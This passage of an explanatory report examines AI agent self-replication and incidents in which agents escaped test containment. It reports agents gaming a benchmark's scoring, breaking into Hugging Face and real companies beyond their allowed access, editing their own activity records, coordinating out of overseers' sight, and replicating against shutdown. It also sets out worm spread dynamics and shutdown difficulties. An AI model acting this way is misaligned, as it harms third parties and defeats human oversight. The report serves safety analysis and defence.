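| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A model's propensity to replicate varies with the situation, so no single number describes it. Qwen2.5-72B started too many copies every time under load and never under threat of shutdown, while Claude Sonnet 4 did almost the reverse. The rates are also rough, since a model that starts too many copies a quarter of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of never doing so in ten trials.

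The agents had permission to start copies in the load task, and Zhang and colleagues call replication a legitimate solution there, so doing it is not misbehaviour. The agents that used hosted models copied only their program and settings, which does not meet the strict definition of self-replication that both publications use.

Starting too many copies is a better sign of trouble, but some of the excess looks like poor engineering. A Qwen model with eight billion weights chose a decoy service that the researchers had planted and raised it to ten copies while its own workload stayed high. Models that reasoned in writing before acting were somewhat less likely to start too many copies. Qwen3-32B did so in 80 per cent of load trials with reasoning and in all of them without it, a difference of only two trials. Even a poorly engineered agent can do damage, since extra copies cost money and crowd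 out other services. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that added copies without limit on a user's own servers.

The shutdown task is more troubling, because an agent that set up a separate service was undoing a deliberate decision to take resources back. But the instructions told agents to keep the service available "despite these ongoing reductions", and did not tell them to respect that decision. The researchers also counted a separate service as completing the task, so it is hard to treat setting one up as a sign of disobedience.

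The study's headline finding is that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Fourteen of the 21 set-ups started too many copies in at least half the trials of one task or the other. But success in the shutdown task required at least three copies in the new service, and every model that succeeded was counted as starting too many copies at least as often as it succeeded. Some of the copying counted as uncontrolled may therefore have been what the task required.

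A variant of the load task tested obedience more directly by forbidding agents to consume or interfere with any of the servers' resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer started any copies, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 still started copies in every trial. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but by their own figures Sonnet 4 did not. This is among the clearest rule-breaking in the study, although Sonnet 4 never started more copies than the job needed and the instructions left it no obvious way to do the job without them.

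When the researchers added a warning that failure would lead to shutdown and replacement, o4-mini's replication rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent. They took this as a sign that models disregard rules to preserve themselves. But the model replicated in only one more trial than before, which cannot support that conclusion.

### Claude agents that sabotaged one another

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents released self-replicating software without being asked to. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the researchers started three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and gave them conflicting instructions for translating a shared program from Python into another programming language.

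Sometimes an agent realised that another was in its way and asked for human help. TechRadar reports that in other runs, the agents wrote scripts that kept shutting down one another's programs, then used "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

Only the malware copied itself, not Claude. It was a weapon in a dispute over a shared program, and the agents were still trying to finish the work they had been given. The result is also evidence about whether copies of one model would cooperate, since these three agents had identical weights and still fought because their instructions conflicted. The researchers set up the conflict deliberately, so the experiment gives little idea of how often this would happen, but SecurityWeek reports that they modelled it on behaviour Anthropic had already seen in real use.

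### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. According to a technical report from OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

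OpenAI had removed several safeguards so that it could measure what the models could do. It had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests, and it ran them without the standing instructions and automatic review that its public products have. It also was not running its usual monitors on the models' written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up can reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a hundredfold, and concluded that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

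The incident began with tasks the agents could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some of the unsolved tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use could not give it access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, examined what the agents were trying to achieve. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could already have passed. In both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI stresses their search for solutions online, while METR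 thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Having many copies made a large difference to the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 found an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Only one agent had to start the board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. From then on, any of them could use what another had discovered. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI noted that this let the agents pool the computing power of runs it had meant to keep separate.

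The agent that started the board also passed its research to a later agent that had the same task and became the coordinator. This meant the work could continue after the first agent's run ended, which is also an effect of self-replication. But this was not self-replication, because OpenAI had started both agents.

OpenAI's account describes no model copying its own weights. The agents did gain some unauthorised computing by keeping access to another cloud company's servers and running commands on Hugging Face's for days. In an unrelated training run in May, other agents had set up a small program of their own on Hugging Face. OpenAI could still end the test, because the models were running on its hardware. It began stopping the runs on 19 July, when an alert led it to investigate, but the attack on Hugging Face was already over.

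The agents' attempts to hide their actions are harder to dismiss. They looked for ways to alter their own activity records, and METR found that they had succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Other agents refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop private data from leaving Hugging Face. But one agent that had concluded the attack was unauthorised went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

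METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Still, they had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, far more than outsiders usually see.

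### Notes on a public wiki

Weeks earlier, thousands of agents believed to be OpenAI's had used an abandoned but publicly readable German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, according to a Reuters report described in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* reports around 18,000 messages on a handful of wikis between 11 May and 22 June, posted under more than 3,700 names.

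Each agent's task was to look up a series of US statistics, with only seconds to answer each question. Its instructions did not mention other agents. The people who investigated the messages do not know whether the agents were being trained or tested, so it is hard to say which safeguards OpenAI would normally have applied. In a statement quoted in Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment, meaning the system failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. Volunteers later traced the agents to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, according to another report in Fortune (2026).

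The agents came closest to replication when they protected their notes. The programmer Simon Willison describes how, on 19 June, the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names that would come last. This gave them storage for information that other agents could use, but they did not copy themselves or gain computing power. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, though there was a brief burst of edits on another topic in early July.

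The agents may have backed up their notes because the notes helped them answer questions in time, and losing them would have lowered their scores. This explanation is simpler than self-preservation, but it still raises some concern, because an agent that protects useful notes from deletion might protect a useful copy of itself for the same reason.

### Claude in tests that were not sealed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests came from an outside company, Irregular, and required Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation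 with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The models had their normal safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. Three models were involved, and they behaved quite differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and continued anyway, apparently assuming that the exercise covered it.
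- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

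Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of these runs. Mythos 5 did briefly seek resources, on a very small scale and as a step towards another goal. It needed a small sum of money to open an account and tried several ways to get it, all of which failed. It stopped trying as soon as it found a way to do without the money.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. When the real internet was easier to recognise, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded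 that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The research model may have stopped its attack by luck, because it continued most of the time when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always wrote beforehand that they were in a simulation, which was true, so it is unclear how they would act against real targets.

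The assessment added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four cases, a single instance worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done, which distinguishes them from the Hugging Face attack.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar tests would produce around 40 such runs. The true rate depends heavily on the tests, and four of the six runs came from the same exercise, but rare behaviour matters more in software that runs in many copies because it has more chances to occur.

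Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the internet through a similar mistake in Irregular's tests.

### Loss of control or bad security

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Amodei cited it when he warned that agents might turn the internet into a botnet. But Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with extremely lax security, and that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the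 attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

OpenAI's findings support much of Misra's explanation. The company had trained models on tasks where agents could work together, and it believes the habit spread to tasks where they were supposed to work alone. Complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and training then reinforced it.

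There is also good evidence of negligence. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service, and the people on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. The negligence is even clearer in Anthropic's case, because neither it nor Irregular had checked that the test machines were offline. "Extremely lax" describes OpenAI's barriers less fairly, because the agents got past them by finding previously unknown flaws.

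But the behaviour can still be harmful even if training explains it. Researchers who worry about loss of control mostly expect it to come from training that rewards the wrong things, which doesn't require a model to develop an agenda unrelated to its work. The agents at OpenAI pursued a goal that people had set, using means those people had forbidden, and some of the agents recognised this at the time. Better security would have kept them away from Hugging Face without changing what they were trying to do.

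The incidents are fairly strong evidence that current agents will break rules and break into computers to finish a task, at least when the task is to hack something and the usual safeguards are off. Most of the incidents began when an agent could not complete its task as intended, which suggests that training models to stop and report a broken task would help. OpenAI says it is now training its models to do this.

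They are much weaker evidence about self-replication, because nothing in the companies' accounts shows an agent trying to set up a copy of itself elsewhere. One possible reason is that an agent that only has to find a flag, and already runs on its developer's hardware, has little use for a second machine that can run the model. In the load task, where extra copies did help, most of the models readily started them. Agents with long-running work and a deadline or shutdown to get around would have more reason to copy themselves, but few published tests have put strong models in that position.

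Replication may also start on a much smaller scale, inside the companies that build the models. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR judged that agents working at the major AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments. According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of incidents across these companies.

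## Past worms, expert forecasts and whether a spread could be stopped

If AI agents started spreading without permission, people would have to find them and shut them down. People have been fighting ordinary computer worms since 1988. Defenders brought most outbreaks under control within days or weeks, but seldom removed every copy.

### Seven outbreaks

The first worms were meant to be useful. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto wrote five that did harmless jobs, such as posting announcements. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) recount in *Code-Red* that researchers dropped the idea when they realised how badly a faulty worm could behave. At six in the evening on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, then a graduate student, released a short program that proved to be such a worm. By half past midnight, computers across the United States were grinding to a halt because it was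 using up all their resources, and a Harvard programmer was warning others about it.

| Worm | Machines infected | Speed | Damage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | About a tenth of the internet | Hours | Overloaded computers | Programmers took it apart and shared fixes |
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 | Under 14 hours | $2.6 billion, including later strains | Its own code told it to stop, but it came back in August |
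| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | About 10 minutes | Cancelled flights, failed cash machines | It ran out of vulnerable machines, and filters then blocked its traffic |
| Conficker (2008) | Several million | About two months | Disrupted networks, including the French navy's | An industry group cut off its instructions, but many copies remained |
| Mirai (2016) | Over 600,000 at its peak | 65,000 on the first day | Attacks that made major websites unreachable | Police caught its authors, but others reused the code |
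| WannaCry (2017) | Hundreds of thousands | Days | Disruption to Britain's National Health Service | A researcher triggered a stop mechanism in its code |
| NotPetya (2017) | No reliable total | Hours | Over $10 billion | Victims disconnected their systems and rebuilt them |

The Slammer figures come from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003). The Mirai figures come from *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* by 字母榜 (2026), a Chinese article on botnets. The damage figures for 2017 come from Guan and colleagues.

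The number of infected machines is a poor guide to how serious an outbreak was. As the network engineer Donelan (2001) remarked in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, 350,000 machines was no longer a large number by then, whereas the Morris worm had reached an estimated tenth of the internet. Slammer infected far fewer machines than Code Red and carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted airlines and banks.

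In five of the seven cases, Microsoft had published a fix before the worm appeared. The fix for Slammer was about six months old. The fix for Code Red came out on 26 June 2001, more than three weeks before the main outbreak on 19 July. When the worm became active again on 1 August, after two weeks of publicity, it still infected about 275,000 machines within a day, only a quarter fewer than in July. Restarting a computer removed Code Red, but so many copies were scanning for targets that some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the fix.

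Defenders were also lucky that some worms had a built-in way to stop, which the next worm may not have. Code Red stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to stop on the 20th of each month, and WannaCry stopped because a researcher happened to find an off switch in its code.

### Why speed decides who can respond

Moore and colleagues found that Code Red's spread roughly followed the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations that grow until they run out of room:

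di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and di/dt is how fast that share is growing. β is the number of machines that one copy would infect per unit of time if all the others were still uninfected. This β is unrelated to the one in the equation for research progress. A copy adds no new infection when it reaches a machine that already has the worm, so only a fraction 1 − i of its attempts add to the spread.

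At the start i is close to zero, so 1 − i is close to one and the worm grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 ÷ β. Growth then slows as uninfected machines become scarce. The worm takes a little over six of the early doubling times to go from infecting 10 per cent of the vulnerable machines to infecting 90 per cent.

For Code Red, β was about 1.6 an hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. The figure of 37 minutes in the Slammer study seems to be 1 ÷ β, the time the worm took to grow 2.7-fold. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. It then grew more slowly than the equation predicts because its own traffic clogged the networks.

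Growing a hundred-thousandfold takes about 17 doublings at any speed, but the time this leaves for a response varies enormously.

| Doubling time | Case | Time for 17 doublings | Growth while defenders take one day to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | Slammer | 2 minutes 25 seconds | The worm has run out of machines |
| 26 minutes | Code Red | 7 hours | The worm has run out of machines |
| 1 hour | Every copy makes another each hour | 17 hours | The worm has probably run out of machines |
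| 2 days | A slow AI replicator | 34 days | 1.4-fold |

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a presentation on the 2003 outbreak, Moore and colleagues estimated that defenders had between 30 seconds and a minute to do anything useful. Many sites started filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, and filtering was easy because almost no legitimate traffic looked like it. But by then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that the filters relieved congestion but did not limit the spread at all, and that only automatic defences could work against a worm this fast.

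When the number of infected machines doubles every two days, defenders have time to discuss a response. If they notice the outbreak at 1,000 machines and need a week to agree on what to do, it will have grown to about 11,000, which is much worse but still manageable.

It is uncertain which row an AI replicator would belong in. Each copy in Palisade's chain took 30 to 60 minutes, but the researchers had told the copies where to go next. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on cheap household devices to double over days. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Its numbers also grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, possibly because copies on machines without suitable chips had to share the few models running elsewhere. If so, a larger population would not spread proportionally faster unless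 it also captured more chips. Guan and colleagues expect the process to speed up as models and chips improve.

### What AI adds and what it costs the spreader

An ordinary worm can no longer infect a machine once the flaw it exploits has been fixed. If a worm adapts to each target, fixing one flaw gives much less protection, because the next copy may get into the cleaned machine through another.

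In the Toronto experiment, only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies kept trying and often succeeded where earlier ones had failed. On the three machines whose flaws had become public only in 2026, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded. These rates would be lower in a well-run company, because the test network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other.

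Fixes would still matter, since each one removes a way for the worm to spread, and it needs at least one. But defenders would have to quickly fix every published flaw that affects their machines. Large technology companies may manage that. The Associated Press reports that schools, hospitals and water-treatment plants can take years to update software and build defences.

This flexibility requires the spreader to carry a language model. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit in one small packet of data. Code Red was about 4 kilobytes and Nimda, another worm from 2001, about 60. The compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B is 17.5 gigabytes, more than 40 million times the size of Slammer. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a single copy would take 23 minutes to arrive, more than twice as long as Slammer took to spread around the world. Sending the file to 75,000 machines would require transferring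 1.3 million gigabytes.

An agent that copies only its instructions avoids this cost, since its text files are slightly smaller than Nimda.

Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely anytime soon. He said evidence that these models could replicate on other systems would make the fear more realistic, but that today's best models need "massive data centers just to run them".

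That overstates the requirement, because two ordinary servers with eight H100 chips each could hold a one-terabyte model. The Palisade and Toronto experiments had also already produced evidence of replication, though with much smaller models than Thickstun had in mind. But the core of the objection still holds, because most machines on the internet can't run a capable model. In the logistic equation, scarce targets mean a lower β, because each copy has to search longer for every machine it can use.

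Having few vulnerable machines gives only partial protection against a worm. Before 2003, experts thought that fewer than 20,000 vulnerable machines would be too thinly spread across the internet to sustain one. They changed their minds because of the Slammer worm. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

AI can also contribute to an outbreak without being part of what spreads. Researchers at Calif, a security company, used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and pass itself to each victim's contacts. Such a worm can be as small and fast as any written by hand, and it needs no special chips on the machines it reaches. In the near term, these worms may well be a larger danger than worms that spread AI itself.

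### Amodei's forecast

Amodei warned that agents might turn the whole internet into a botnet within 6 to 12 months in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September 2026 that urged AI companies to slow down. Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident as an example and called the agents involved a "fanatically devoted collective", according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Amodei thought the damage, perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

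The forecast was part of a plan in which Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, on the same terms as employees. Amodei also called for democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should slow and made the same promise about evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic would gain if governments restricted open-weight models, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not show whether the forecast is right.

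Security specialists disagreed about the forecast. In an interview for *The agents that could take over the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm of this kind "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they would happen. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought a takeover of the whole internet was nearly impossible and said it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. By contrast, Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said a swarm doesn't have to be perfect to be dangerous, since thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption.

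Dhamani's question matters because the forecast combines two claims, and one is more plausible than the other. Taken literally, a takeover of the internet has no precedent. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, according to 字母榜. More than 20 billion devices are connected to the internet, so the four botnets had reached about one in 7,000. Even the fastest worm could not take over the rest, because it can spread only to machines it can get into, and the internet's machines run very different software.

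Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars is easier to imagine. NotPetya did over $10 billion of damage while reaching only a tiny part of the internet, so the forecast requires an attack tens of times worse rather than control of every network. An attack through a few widely used software suppliers might be enough. Researchers have already linked OpenAI's agents to a small case of tampering with such a supplier, in which hundreds of malicious packages were uploaded in May to RubyGems, a site that distributes software. As of mid-September, RubyGems had not confirmed who was responsible.

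Notch's complaint also has substance. Sabin notes that the essay gave few specifics, and that the agents it drew on had been taking a hacking test with their safeguards switched off. They also ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout. A persistent botnet would need agents that could keep running on machines whose owners wanted to remove them, and the Hugging Face incident did not show that they could. Better models would make the attack more effective, but persistence is a separate ability. The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027.

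### Whether anyone could shut it down

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR thought that governments would struggle to eliminate rogue agents once the agents had spread into many separate groups, because finding one group would not necessarily reveal the others. In the 2024 debate over Segerie's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspected that cutting off such agents completely might be considerably harder than slowing AI development, since it could require controlling who buys or rents ordinary eight-chip servers anywhere in the world. Others in the debate compared the agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have rarely eliminated entirely.

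The strength of this argument depends on whether the groups have separate weaknesses. Imagine 100 groups, each with a 95 per cent chance of being found within a year. If finding one doesn't help to find the others, the chance of finding all 100 in that year is only 0.6 per cent. If they all have the same flaw, a method that finds one may find every group. Copies of one model share many faults, which favours the defenders. Agents that adapt to their surroundings or switch to different models would gradually share fewer faults.

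Past worms offer evidence on both sides of whether a spread could be stopped. Conficker is the clearest example of a worm that defenders failed to eliminate, since hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it a decade after it appeared. But it had long since stopped mattering much, because nobody could give it useful instructions and people were replacing the old computers it infected. Defenders have usually succeeded in making outbreaks small and harmless. The worry about AI is that surviving agents might change, for example by learning to use newly published flaws, which leftover copies of Conficker cannot do.

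To shrink an outbreak, defenders need to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Adding removal to the logistic equation gives

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

where γ (gamma) is the share of running copies that defenders remove per unit of time. The equation assumes that a cleaned machine can be infected again, which is often wrong for an ordinary worm after a fix but quite realistic for one that adapts. If γ is larger than β, the outbreak dies out. Otherwise it settles at a share of 1 − γ/β.

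An outbreak that would double every two days without removal has a β of about 0.35 a day. If the average copy survives ten days, γ is 0.1 a day and the outbreak settles at 71 per cent of the vulnerable machines. To make it shrink, defenders have to get the average survival time below 2.9 days (for Slammer, the same calculation gives 12 seconds). If they first protect half of the vulnerable machines, β falls by half and the limit rises to 5.8 days. Defenders can therefore stop an outbreak by combining imperfect prevention with imperfect removal.

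Which measures achieve this depends on what the agent copies.

| Measure | Copying the weights | Copying the instructions | Installing another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws and isolating networks | Slows a spread by break-in, but not one on rented machines | Little effect if the copy rents an ordinary server | Slows a spread by break-in, but not one on rented machines |
| Refusal by the model's provider | No effect on a copy that runs its own model | Stops the copy until it finds another model | Stops the original agent but not the installed model |
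| Closure by the hosting company | Works on rented machines | Works on rented servers | Works on rented machines |
| Switching off by the owner | Works if the owner notices | Works if the owner notices | Works if the owner notices |
| Coordinated takedown | Hard, because there is no central server to seize | Easier, because the copies depend on outside companies | Easier while one agent directs the rest |

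Guan and colleagues recommend isolating parts of a network from one another and making every machine check each request for access, so that a break-in doesn't open up the rest of the network. These measures suit an adaptive worm because they work even if defenders don't know which flaw it will use. They also recommend running less software on each machine, and using AI to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does. None of this would stop an agent that pays for its machines. Only the company renting out the machines can do that, and it first has to recognise that its customer is a rogue agent.

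Model providers can respond fastest because they can refuse a customer's requests at once, but this works only for hosted models. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen malicious users move to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. An agent that had copied only its instructions could also switch to an open-source model. It would then need a machine that could run a capable model, or another company willing to run one for it, so the refusal would still make the copy more expensive and perhaps less capable.

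Takedowns have worked best where a botnet relies on central servers. The botnets that the three governments acted against in March consisted mostly of cameras, video recorders and routers, which cannot make their own decisions. When police seize the servers that direct them, the botnet stops working even though the devices still carry the malicious program. AI copies that run their own models have no central servers to seize. Thickstun described the prospect as shutting a model down "here and there" while it reappears in Russia, where Western police have no reach.

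A small central group of agents could also direct large numbers of ordinary hijacked devices. This setup would need far less compute than running a model on every machine, so the limit that Rob T. Lee called a leash would restrict it less. But defenders could disable the whole network by finding the few machines that run the agents, a weakness it would share with ordinary botnets.

Greenblatt thought that complete defence might require measures too drastic for organisations to accept, such as releasing large numbers of controlled AI agents to take the money that rogue agents would otherwise steal. Something a little like this happened in August 2003, when an unknown programmer released a worm called Welchia, which removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix, but generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. AI agents released against rogue agents could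 do much more damage if they went wrong, and their owners might also have trouble calling them back.
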